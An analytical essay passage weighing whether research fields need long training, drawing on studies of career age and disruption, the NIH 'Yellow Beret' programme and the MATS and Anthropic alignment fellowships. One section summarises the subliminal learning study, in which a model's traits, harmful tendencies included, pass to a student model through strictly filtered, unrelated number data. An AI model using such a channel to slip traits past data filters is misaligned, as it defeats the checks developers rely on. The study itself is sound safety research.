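AI is the tool most likely to test this argument. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who didn't. If AI caused the earlier leadership, it has already recovered a noticeable part of the delay. But ambitious and well-funded scientists probably adopt new tools first, and they would have led groups early anyway. Publishing more also helps scientists win posts, even if AI didn't reduce how much they had to learn.

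The third argument is that decaying institutions would produce the same trends as a growing burden of knowledge. Established researchers review each other's grants and favour people they know, so the same group keeps winning grants as it ages. Cautious funders prefer large, laborious projects that add a little to existing work, which makes teams bigger and careers narrower. Universities whose reputation depends on exclusivity add hurdles as more people apply.

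Jones's patent data are the best evidence against the institutional explanation. Most inventors work outside universities, and companies have neither tenure nor peer-reviewed grants, yet Jones found larger teams and later starts among inventors too. A decline in academic institutions is unlikely to have caused the same pattern in industry.

This reply is incomplete, because companies recruit from universities, so an unnecessarily long doctorate delays company inventors too. The growth of teams and the decline in switching between fields are stronger evidence than the age trend, which was small and later partly reversed. Institutional decay still plausibly explains why a biologist wins her first grant only at 41, but it does not explain well why companies' inventions now need more inventors.

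### Career age and disruptive work

Late starts would matter more if scientists became less original with experience. In May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published a study in *Science* that looked for such a decline among 12.5 million scientists. The sample consists of people who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). The study counts their age from their first publication.

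Cui and his co-authors distinguished two kinds of originality. A novel paper draws on earlier work that people had not previously connected. A disruptive paper, as in Risha and colleagues' study of generalists, is one that later authors cite without its sources. The usual score for disruption is

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

where N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both, and N_k is the number that cite only the references. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it along with its references, and 20 cite only the references. Its score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. The scale runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its sources, to +1, when nobody cites the sources any more.

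Scientists' papers became more novel, less disruptive and more reliant on older work as their careers went on. Pittwire (2026) reports that the average age of their references rose by about a month for each year of their careers, and that the paper they cited most had typically appeared two years before their own first publication. Senior scientists seem to pass these habits on, since younger colleagues cited older work when collaborating with them, and authors added older references between the preprint and the published version.

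In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier version of the study, Cui, Wu and Evans found that the average age of cited work was about seven years in computer science and about thirteen in mathematics. Scientists who changed institution or topic, or worked with younger people, cited newer work than their peers did.

Beginners show the opposite tendency. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, analysed 28 million articles from 1971 to 2020 and counted the first-time authors on each. Teams with a larger share of beginners scored higher on disruption in every decade and in all 146 disciplines with enough data. The correlation was 0.11 overall and 0.12 in machine learning, so the share of beginners accounts for only about one per cent of the variation. Beginners did best alongside early-career colleagues or co-authors with disruptive earlier work. Beginners' papers received fewer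 citations overall.

The two studies disagree about novelty. Kamal and Baten found that teams with more beginners combined sources in more unusual ways, whereas Cui and his co-authors attribute such combinations to experienced scientists. The studies measure novelty differently, and Cui's follows people through their careers while Kamal and Baten's compares teams. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found that, across 41 million papers, the more novel ones tended to be less disruptive, so a scientist who moves towards unusual combinations will usually produce less disruptive work. Ageing may be causing a single change in how scientists work that affects both their novelty and disruption scores.

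Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, doubt that the score measures originality at all. They point out that a paper with only three relevant citations can score 0.33, if two of the citing papers cite it alone and the third also cites its references. When they relabelled Cui and his co-authors' chart of countries, Iraq and Nigeria came top, with more than 55 per cent of their papers counting as disruptive. China, which the study had presented as a young and disruptive country, came 66th, with 26.9 per cent. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the score may reflect local citing habits, or the position of small and poorly funded research systems.

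Following the same people over time avoids comparisons between countries, but a scientist's disruption score can still fall when her ideas are as original as ever. If she cites older and better-known work, many other papers will cite her references too, which raises N_j and N_k and lowers her score. Beginners in Kamal and Baten's data cited less popular work, which would raise their scores. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also found that disruption falls with career age, using several variants of the measure, but they all depend on citations and so share this weakness.

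The study's claim about retirement is weaker still. Cui and his co-authors argued that American scientists began citing older work than British ones because compulsory retirement ended in the United States in 1994. Larrègue and Gingras note that the difference was statistically significant in only two years and amounted to about 0.3 years. References had been getting older in both countries long before 1994. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, and they don't score higher than the United States.

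王 (2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, reports on a study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. They wrote fewer highly disruptive papers over time, but their chance of writing one that later work did not displace rose from about 1 per cent to 2.2 per cent. Balazs Aczel, who was not involved in the study, warned that a young author with a bold idea may invite a senior one to sign the paper, so readers can't tell from the names whose idea it was. The same is true when a beginner works on a senior scientist's project.

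None of these studies measures what is lost when researchers start late. They count years since first publication, so someone who first publishes at 35 counts as a beginner just like someone who does so at 22. Kamal and Baten acknowledge that they could not separate beginners by age or earlier training. If the pattern is real, it suggests that long exposure to a field's habits reduces disruption, which would be a reason to bring in newcomers of any age. It is not evidence that those newcomers could have managed with less preparation.

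### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would give some researchers independence early and compare them with similar people who waited. NIH already gives a few researchers this chance through grants such as the DP5, which about a dozen people a year receive as their first major award, at a median age of about 34. A study could compare these winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. If the winners' later work was as good, institutions were the main cause of the wait, but if they did worse on problems that needed wide knowledge, the extra years had been useful. The winners are exceptional, though, so the result might not hold for a typical postdoctoral researcher.

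A sudden increase in money or posts offers another test, because more places should shorten a queue but wouldn't reduce the amount researchers have to learn. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, yet the average age at which PhDs won a first grant was still 41.7 in 2004, and NIH describes the 1990s and 2000s as a period of substantial increases in that age. This counts somewhat against a simple shortage of money, but it doesn't rule out a queue, because universities may have used the money to take on more trainees, who then competed for the next round of grants.

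Grant records and patents contain almost nothing about what researchers know, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted. Tests of that knowledge would help more. If newcomers who start late know more than earlier ones did and use it in their work, they have spent the extra years learning. The delay was a wait for independence if they knew enough at 30 and spent the next decade carrying out other people's projects.

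A field that is building its own training can act on both explanations before it knows which is right. If knowledge is the obstacle, the field can write good textbooks, decide which parts of machine learning a newcomer can skip, and put specialists into teams that cover the gaps. If institutions are the obstacle, a good curriculum won't help much, and the field would do better to keep the number of trainees in line with the number of research jobs and let promising people choose small projects of their own early on. Otherwise a fellowship of a few months could turn into something like a postdoctoral career, with graduates of one short programme entering a second and a third while they wait for a post.

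The chemistry departments also show why it is risky to read anything into the average age of alignment researchers, which fast growth keeps low. When hiring slows, the average will rise mostly because fewer young researchers are joining, but people may blame the growing literature.

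## A short research apprenticeship for physicians: the NIH programme of 1965 to 1975

NIH runs its own laboratories and a research hospital in Bethesda, Maryland. About 1,900 young doctors who applied between 1965 and 1975 trained there in research for two or three years. Very few had a research doctorate, and many applied mainly to stay out of Vietnam. Their careers are some of the best evidence on whether a short apprenticeship can turn someone into a researcher.

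### The doctor draft

From 1950 the United States had a special draft for doctors, who owed the government two years of service. In the late 1960s about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year were drafted. NIH belonged to the Public Health Service, a uniformed service outside the armed forces, so two years in NIH laboratories met the obligation. The trainees called themselves "Yellow Berets", an ironic contrast to the army's Green Berets, and later used the name with some pride.

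The draft changed who applied to NIH's Associate Training Programs. The programmes grew from about 15 doctors in 1953 to 68 in 1960 and peaked at 229 in 1973 (Klein 1998, *The Legacy of the "Yellow Berets"*). Once the draft ended, NIH struggled to fill its places, and by 1980 it had only 76 associates. About a fifth of eligible male medical graduates applied in 1963, and by anecdotal accounts nearly four-fifths did in 1971. Anthony Fauci, who later directed NIH's infectious-disease institute, said he went because he had no choice, and thought he would otherwise probably have practised medicine in Manhattan.

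Associates usually arrived after an internship and a year of hospital training. They stayed for two years, with the option of a third, and a senior NIH scientist mentored each of them. Clinical associates divided their time between patients and the laboratory, research associates spent most of theirs in the laboratory, and staff associates also learned to administer research. They could all take evening courses in the basic sciences.

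Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at NIH, thought associates should choose their own problems instead of acting as servants in their mentors' research. In practice, according to Klein, their freedom depended on their earlier experience and initiative. John Gallin, who had worked in a laboratory before, designed his own projects.

### Comparing participants with rejected applicants

Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *This Month in Science History November 2025* (2025) lists six Nobel laureates among the programme's alumni. This is weak evidence that the training worked, because NIH was choosing from the most promising medical graduates in the country, some of whom would have done well anywhere.

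A fairer comparison became possible in 2015, when an NIH archivist found boxes of index cards at the National Archives. The cards recorded people who had passed a first screen and interviewed at NIH but had not joined the programme. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) used the cards to follow 3,075 men up to 2017, of whom 1,929 had taken part and 1,146 had not. Only one of the 3,075 seems to have served in Vietnam, so combat doesn't explain why the two groups' careers differed.

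The participants had been stronger candidates from the start. They had published an average of 1.0 papers before applying, compared with 0.6 for the others, and 38 per cent belonged to a medical honour society, compared with 26 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each applicant's chance of attending, p, from his medical school, publications, honours and other details on record. They then weighted the applicants as follows:

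weight = 1/p for participants, and 1/(1 − p) for the others

Suppose 100 applicants each had an 80 per cent chance of attending, and 80 did. Each of those 80 gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the other 20 gets a weight of 5, so both groups count as 100 people. Repeating this for every probability of attending makes the two groups similar in everything the researchers could measure. For later-career results, they added a second weight to account for the chance of leaving research straight after training.

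| Outcome | Participants | Others | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | +17 percentage points |
| Last job in research | 52% | 30% | +19 percentage points |
| Publications after training | 77.8 | 37.3 | +64% |
| Citations | 5,131 | 1,988 | +78% |
| NIH grants (2015 dollars) | $12.4 million | $4.5 million | +85% |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | +2.5 percentage points |

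The "research elite" means winners of a Nobel Prize or certain other major honours and awards. The estimate for grants is the least certain, with a plausible range from about 10 per cent more money to three times as much.

Participation raised the probability of choosing a research post by 17 points from 46 per cent, making that choice about 1.4 times as likely. This is a large effect for two or three years of training. Azoulay and colleagues summarize this first result by saying that participants were twice as likely to choose a research post. That figure refers to the odds, which rose by a factor of 2.17.

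Many of the men who did not take part learned research elsewhere. Participants spent an average of 6.4 years in postgraduate training of all kinds, and non-participants spent 5.9. The study therefore mostly compares NIH with ordinary medical and research training rather than with an immediate start in practice. When the researchers left out 218 non-participants who had gone straight from hospital training into independent careers, the participants' advantage in publications fell from 64 to 48 per cent. The lower figure is a better guide to what NIH added for someone who would have had some research training anyway.

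### What the associates learned

The kind of research alumni went on to do is the clearest sign that NIH taught them something specific. Among people who kept publishing, participants wrote about 120 per cent more basic science papers than similar non-participants, 54 per cent more papers applying laboratory methods to disease, and 54 per cent more on clinical trials. They wrote only 12 per cent more clinical papers of other kinds, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

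This matches how alumni described the place. Fauci recalled that an associate would notice something at a patient's bedside, take the question to the laboratory, and bring the answer back. At NIH, Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown saw patients with an inherited form of very high cholesterol. They later traced the disease to a missing receptor, a discovery that won them a Nobel Prize and helped lead to statins.

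Participants also trained more researchers who went on to succeed. Azoulay and colleagues counted junior scientists who had been first author on a paper with one of these doctors as senior author and who later won their own R01 grant. Participants averaged 0.76 such trainees and non-participants 0.21. After weighting, the difference was 62 per cent, but it was smaller and no longer statistically significant under a simpler method of calculating the weights.

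It is less clear whether associates learned to choose good problems. The researchers took each person's most cited paper from his training years and counted how many of his later papers as senior author were cited more. Associates wrote 29 per cent more of these than non-participants, even though their training papers had more citations to beat. But the range of uncertainty just includes no difference, and people who publish more have more chances to beat their earlier work. Citations also don't show whose idea a paper was.

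Participants' research did not become noticeably broader or narrower than the comparison group's, once the researchers adjusted for the number of papers each person wrote. Except for those who stayed on at NIH, participants also relied no more on peers from their training years, who co-wrote about the same share of later papers in both groups.

People who stayed at NIH for three years or more published 106 per cent more than non-participants, while those who stayed for two published 49 per cent more. The longer apprenticeship may well have taught them more, but those who stayed may also have been more able or more interested in research, since by the end of the second year mentors knew who was good at it and the associates knew whether they liked it. Azoulay and colleagues argue that prestige can't explain the pattern because a third year would add little to a CV, but I am less certain of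 that than they are.

 Staying on with a mentor's support could itself have impressed employers.

### Training or talent

NIH accepted hardly any women, because a woman would have taken a place that could keep a man out of Vietnam. Geraldine Schechter, a haematologist whose husband was an associate, had little research training and never built a research group. She told Klein, "whether that was my training or my talent, I cannot say."

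The same doubt applies to the men NIH turned down. Weighting removes only the differences that researchers can measure. The interviewers knew more because they had met the applicants and had references and transcripts, most of which no longer exist. NIH also left no record of its offers, so some non-participants may have declined an offer because they preferred to practise medicine.

Motivation is probably the most important hidden difference between participants and other applicants. Azoulay and colleagues argue that interest in the programme can't explain the results, since everyone had applied. But the military draft weakens this argument, because it gave men who wanted a private practice as much reason to apply as men who wanted to do research. Interviewers might have told them apart quite easily. The weights account for how many NIH institutes each man applied to (3.9 on average for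 participants and 2.9 for the others), which captures some of the difference in motivation but surely not all of it.

In the researchers' defence, unstructured interviews are usually poor at predicting performance. In 1979 a medical school in Houston had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and they did as well as their classmates. Donald Fredrickson, who helped choose NIH's associates, said that picking future scientists was extremely difficult. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got his place partly because his interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Still, the Houston case shows only that interviews failed to predict success in medical training. Interviewers may find it easier to learn whether someone wants a career in research, since they can ask.

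By a rough calculation, hidden differences between the groups would have to matter more than twice as much as the measured ones to account for the whole remaining effect. Participants published 92 per cent more than the others before weighting and 64 per cent more after it, so the measured differences accounted for 28 percentage points. If hidden differences accounted for another 28, the effect would be 36 per cent.

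Azoulay and colleagues used the economist Emily Oster's more formal version of this reasoning. Her measure, δ (delta), is the strength of the link between hidden traits and attendance, divided by the strength of the link between measured traits and attendance. They found that δ would have to be between 1.5 and 2.3, depending on the outcome, to reduce the effect to zero. Economists usually treat anything above 1 as reassuring.

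The test is less reassuring than it looks. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, proved that a δ of 1 or less is always enough to allow an effect in the opposite direction, unless researchers also limit how large the hidden bias can be. Several different effects can fit the same δ, so the estimate can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. In one example, δ had to reach a magnitude of 32 to make the effect zero but only 0.586 to reverse it. They did not examine the NIH study, but their proof applies to the measure it used. It is hard to believe that two years at NIH made people worse researchers, but that judgement rests on common sense rather than on the test.

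Other comparisons are more helpful. Among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing before applying, participants still published far more afterwards, so the effect doesn't depend on people who were already researchers. The results also vary by period:

| Year of application | Participants | Others | Extra publications | Extra chance of a first job in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | 959 | 78 | +103% | +17.5 points |
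| 1970–1972 | 690 | 880 | +77% | +17.3 points |
| 1973–1975 | 280 | 188 | +15% | +13.5 points |

The middle period is the most informative, because the first has very few non-participants. In the last period, the difference in publications between participants and non-participants is too small to distinguish from zero. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that other institutions had begun to offer equally good training. But only 40 per cent of interviewees did not join the programme in those years, compared with 56 per cent in 1970–1972, so weaker selection could also explain the smaller gap.

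The programme probably led more doctors into research, since that result holds in all three periods. Its effect on publications is probably smaller than 64 per cent, because the hidden differences probably favoured the people NIH chose.

Studies of training often compare trainees with rejected applicants. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) compared 119 alumni of a three- to four-year fellowship with 85 unsuccessful applicants. Any such study has to assume that the selectors couldn't see anything important that the researchers can't. A programme could avoid this assumption by accepting its clearest candidates as usual and drawing lots among those close to the cut-off. The draft lottery can't provide this random selection for NIH, because doctors had already deferred their service as students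 and were, in effect, not part of the lottery.

### A short apprenticeship after a long education

Only 3.6 per cent of participants had a PhD when they applied, so nearly all of those who became researchers did so without one. Physicians with excellent mentors and two or three years of intensive work evidently did not need a research doctorate, even in a field as deep as medicine.

The physicians already had medical degrees and hospital experience, though, and much of what they knew about disease was useful in research. On average they finished medical school at 26 and completed all their training at about 32, close to the age at which Jones's inventors filed their first patents. NIH changed what they learned during their training but not how long it took. In the same period, it also began funding medical schools to train students for an MD and a PhD together (Kelly, 2024, *Replenishing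 the physician-scientist pipeline in the post–late bloomer era*), so it didn't treat the short route as a replacement for the long one.

The setting would be hard to copy as well. NIH's scientists had ample funding, few teaching duties and no need to compete for outside grants, and they had an exceptional group of trainees because of the draft. Alignment has too few senior researchers who can supervise, so it could not easily give 200 people the same attention at once.

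The closest equivalent to an NIH associate in alignment is an experienced machine-learning engineer who joins a strong research group for two years. A recent graduate on a three-month fellowship brings less knowledge and has an eighth of the time. An NIH associate who took six months to discover that a problem was a bad choice would still have had eighteen months to try something better.

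## Alignment fellowships of a few months

MATS gives its fellows 10 to 12 weeks with a mentor, Anthropic gives its fellows four months, and neither requires a doctorate. Most fellows in both programmes publish something. This does not show that alignment is an exception to the need for long training, because most fellows already had years of relevant study when they started, and the programmes' figures cover papers and jobs much better than fellows' ability to lead their own research.

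### What newcomers have to learn

Most of the training that MATS looked for in applicants to its winter 2023–24 cohort was in subjects older than alignment. It told them that the ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had finished an introductory alignment course, and had experience of technical research at postgraduate level in a subject such as machine learning, mathematics or physics. Reaching postgraduate research takes years, far longer than finishing an introductory course. Some mentors accepted engineering experience in place of research, and MATS encouraged people who fell short to apply anyway.

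The Anthropic Fellows Program asks less of its applicants. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, the main technical requirement is strong Python programming, and applicants don't need machine learning experience. Fellows mostly use open-source models or commercial ones they access over the internet, so they can study how a model behaves without knowing how to build one.

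More detail comes from 31 unsigned analyses of MATS applications that appeared online in May 2026. They almost certainly come from inside MATS, because the overview, MATS (2026), draws on internal records, and MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* credits a Sanyu with noticing a fault in the application form. Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process, according to MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar*. Remarks about saving things "to project memory" suggest that an AI system wrote much of the text. The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables, which are probably more reliable.

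In summer 2026 MATS scored applicants for experimental work with this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS bases half of an applicant's technical mark on machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent on other software engineering and 20 per cent on mathematics. It multiplies the mark for research skills by 0.85 if the applicant's research was in an area adjacent to the mentors' work, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. These weights are MATS's own judgement, but they imply that more than half of a person's research skill carries over from a distant area.

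Different kinds of alignment work need different preparation. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compared the applicants mentors wanted with those they passed over. Interpretability mentors favoured mathematics and research skill, while mentors who study how people can oversee and control AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. Across all experimental work, mentors were no more likely to choose applicants with higher marks for machine-learning engineering. But everyone in the comparison had already passed a screen that rewarded this skill, so the result doesn't show that it is unnecessary.

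People with a strong background seem to pick up interpretability quickly. Neel Nanda runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors for MATS. He wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* that five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had minimal experience of interpretability but were doing very well. Some of his fellows had already written several good interpretability papers. Nanda is unusually selective, though. His applicants do about 12 hours of research as a test, around 32 go through an online programme, and about eight of those join him for the 12 weeks.

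Theory involves less programming and more mathematics, which can come from a very deep field. Jesse Hoogland became interested in how models develop during training while he was a MATS fellow, and now leads an organization that studies this using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics built on algebraic geometry. Newcomers to theory also have trouble knowing which mathematics to learn. Thomas Larsen, another former fellow, recalled that he would otherwise have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty. He liked the mathematics but had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. Theorists can spend years on an irrelevant technique because they don't find out as quickly as experimenters do.

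### The MATS programme

MATS has trained 631 people since late 2021, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. A typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and works in Berkeley and London for 12 weeks. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and the autumn 2026 cohort, which finished on 4 December, ran for only ten weeks. Fellows receive housing, a stipend and money for computing, and a research manager helps them plan their project and make progress on it.

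MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about three-quarters of fellows continue past the advertised 12 weeks into an extension of 6 to 12 months. For those who extend, the whole apprenticeship therefore lasts nine to fifteen months, which is closer than 12 weeks to the two years of an NIH associate.

At least for a time, mentors wanted more fellows than MATS had places for. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors wanted a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit 80. But nearly all the mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported that supervising one more fellow would take time from their own projects.

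MATS is highly selective. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. An AI screen removed 212 of them and scoring removed another 1,187. Mentors then ranked 189 of the remaining 804, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7 per cent of applicants. Of the 687 people who expressed an interest in theory, 36 received offers, though some of these may have been for other kinds of work.

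Nearly half of the applicants whom mentors ranked had applied to an earlier cohort, which gave them at least several extra months to prepare. Mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of all returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. About 15 per cent of MATS fellows had already done another AI safety fellowship.

In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 28 per cent of fellows had a doctorate or were working on one, 30 per cent had or were taking a master's degree, 38 per cent had a bachelor's degree or were still in college, and 3 per cent had no college education. Since 10 per cent had finished a doctorate, MATS doesn't depend on people with PhDs. But most fellows had a postgraduate degree or were working on one, and almost half of the cohort were students, for whom the fellowship added to a long education rather than replacing it.

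Applicants have since become more highly educated. The table in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 per cent between summer 2024 and winter 2026, while the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 per cent. The document's summary gives the opposite trend for both groups. The table does put the doctoral share at only 8 per cent for summer 2026, but that cohort's figures add up to 75 per cent, so about a quarter of the applicants are missing, and many of them may have doctorates.

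### Papers and jobs after MATS

MATS counts more than 220 papers by its fellows, with over 19,000 citations in total. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks how many people in each cohort have published at least one paper. MATS numbers its extensions separately, so readers can also use the table to compare fellows who stayed on with those who left.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
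|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| All four | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

In every cohort, fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to publish. More time probably helped, because a few months is barely enough to run experiments, write them up and wait for reviewers. But MATS decides who can stay, so those who did may have been more promising to begin with, as with the longer-serving NIH associates. Only 12 of 87 fellows in the winter 2026 cohort had published, but the cohort had begun four months before the analysis.

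About five months after the extension that ended in July 2024, MATS found that 75 per cent of participants had released some results, on a broader count that includes blog posts and software. Of those, 57 per cent had work accepted at a conference, or around 43 per cent of all participants. Most participants also hoped to join one of the companies building the most advanced AI, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded by then.

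Jobs elsewhere in the field are much more common. MATS now says that 75 per cent of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, compared with the 80 per cent it gave in its call for summer 2026 applications. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. About a tenth of alumni have helped to found organizations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, who came to MATS from a doctorate in machine learning, thinks Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

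### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic opened its programme in December 2024. It lasted six months at first and took 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper on AI safety. Over 80 per cent of that early group produced papers.

The fellowship now lasts four months. Anthropic reported in autumn 2026 that more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 per cent of them had published work from their fellowship. The share may have fallen because the programme is shorter, because the intake is larger and more varied, or because recent fellows have had less time to publish. The earlier figure was also sensitive to small changes, since it came from a group of 10 to 15. If two more fellows had published, it would have risen by at least 13 percentage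 points.

Anthropic has also lowered its figure for fellows who went on to join the company full-time, from over 40 per cent to over 35 per cent. Either share is high, but Anthropic chose these people and watched them work for four months before deciding whom to hire, so the fellowship is partly a long job interview. The company could learn a great deal about the fellows in that time, so the share could be high even if the fellows learned very little.

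Anthropic's fellows work full-time on experiments in areas that matter to the company, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic cares more about whether applicants can carry out research than about their credentials, and it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with their mentor.

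### Two projects from question to result

Anthropic lists subliminal learning among its fellows' main results. Developers often train one model on text written by another, after removing anything harmful. The fellows' project tested whether a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait.

The researchers told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers, which never mentioned owls. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it showed the same preference. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even when the researchers filtered the data strictly. But the effect appeared only when the teacher and the student had started as the same model. This suggests that the numbers affect only a student whose internal workings already resemble the teacher's, and that they carry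 no hidden message that any reader could decode.

The experiment needed a clever question and careful controls more than years of background reading. Much of it ran through OpenAI's commercial training service. Explaining the result takes more knowledge. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The paper concentrates on models that anyone can download, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains models. Someone who knew only how to use that service could have made the discovery but could not have tested this explanation.

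Nina Panickssery's project at MATS in summer 2023 was about changing a model's behaviour without retraining it. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Panickssery and her co-authors collected questions with two possible answers, one showing a trait such as flattering the user and one not, and recorded the activations a for each. They then calculated the average difference over n questions:

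v = (1/n) Σ [a(answer with the trait) − a(answer without it)]

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The mathematics is no harder than subtraction and averaging, but Panickssery had to know where in the network to apply it and how to check that the model still worked properly. The paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, won an award at a leading conference on language processing in 2024. She joined Anthropic and now mentors others.

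Neither programme has recorded who first proposed these questions. At Anthropic, mentors usually pitch ideas and fellows develop them, so a mentor probably proposed the idea of subliminal learning. Panickssery's mentor was Evan Hubinger, an experienced alignment researcher, and other researchers had already steered models by adding to their activations. The projects show that fellows can do important work within months, but they don't show that fellows can find such questions alone.

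The subliminal learning paper also had an experienced lead author. He appears to be the Alex Cloud who, according to Turner and Cloud, was co-mentoring a MATS group in summer 2024. If so, one of the best-known results of a fellowship open to newcomers came from someone who was already training other researchers.

### Do degrees and research experience predict success?

MATS asks mentors to rate each fellow's skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well application data predicted the average of these ratings. The data included the applicant's highest degree, coding-test score and background and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' marks for publications and research independence.

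According to the summary, applications explain less than 25 per cent of the variation in ratings in every cohort, but the table has higher figures for two of the three. However, any model with several predictors and few people will appear to explain some of the variation by chance. The last column below is a rough estimate of how much, assuming five predictors in the first cohort and nine in the other two, as the list of features suggests.

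| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 33.9% | 13.6% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26.4% | 16.7% |

In the first cohort, applications predicted outcomes no better than noise. They had some predictive value in the other two, but less than the table suggests. No single feature, including the applicant's degree, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. The score for research independence seemed to matter in the two cohorts that had it.

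According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the four marks mentors give each fellow. A mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to give high marks on all four, so the marks can't distinguish someone with good research judgement from someone who carries out instructions well.

Selection also makes the lack of a link with degrees hard to interpret. The same problem arises with the coding test, which predicted who got into MATS but had correlations with mentors' ratings of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts, according to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* The analysis takes this as strong evidence against using the test. But people with low scores must have had some other strength to be admitted, and that strength would have helped their ratings.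 Programming could matter a lot for alignment research and still not correlate with success among people already selected.

The same applies to doctorates. If doctoral training helps, but MATS admits people without it only when they are exceptionally talented, mentors would rate the two groups about equally and the degree would look useless. To find out whether training matters, MATS would need to know how the rejected applicants would have done.

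In MATS's model for predicting who would publish, applicants' publication records were the strongest predictor in the two cohorts where reviewers had rated them. People who have published before may know more about research, or they may just be more likely to finish papers. The model scored between 0.72 and 0.78 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would probably score lower on new applicants, because MATS built and tested it on the same people, and one cohort had only 21 of them.

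Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, was more definite in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average than those with less. The application data fit this but are too limited to confirm it, and they give even less support to the idea that newcomers can do without research experience.

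### What the fellows would have done otherwise

The employment figures come either from alumni who chose to reply to a survey or from counts whose methods MATS has not explained on its website. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment, including 29 per cent who were doing so independently. If none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, the share among all alumni was 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it was 90 per cent. The survey can't establish where in that range the true share lies, but it is probably nearer the top, since MATS's later count is also around three-quarters.

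Many fellows would have been doing alignment research anyway. When asked at the start of the winter 2023–24 programme what they would otherwise be doing, 24 per cent of fellows said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 per cent said alignment research with one. Another 21 per cent expected to work at a technology company outside alignment. A programme that recruits people already committed to a field will have alumni who work in that field, even if it teaches them nothing.

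Alumni think that MATS made a difference. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. However, that figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and many of the publications were blog posts. Only 10 per cent thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8 per cent thought it had greatly improved the quality.

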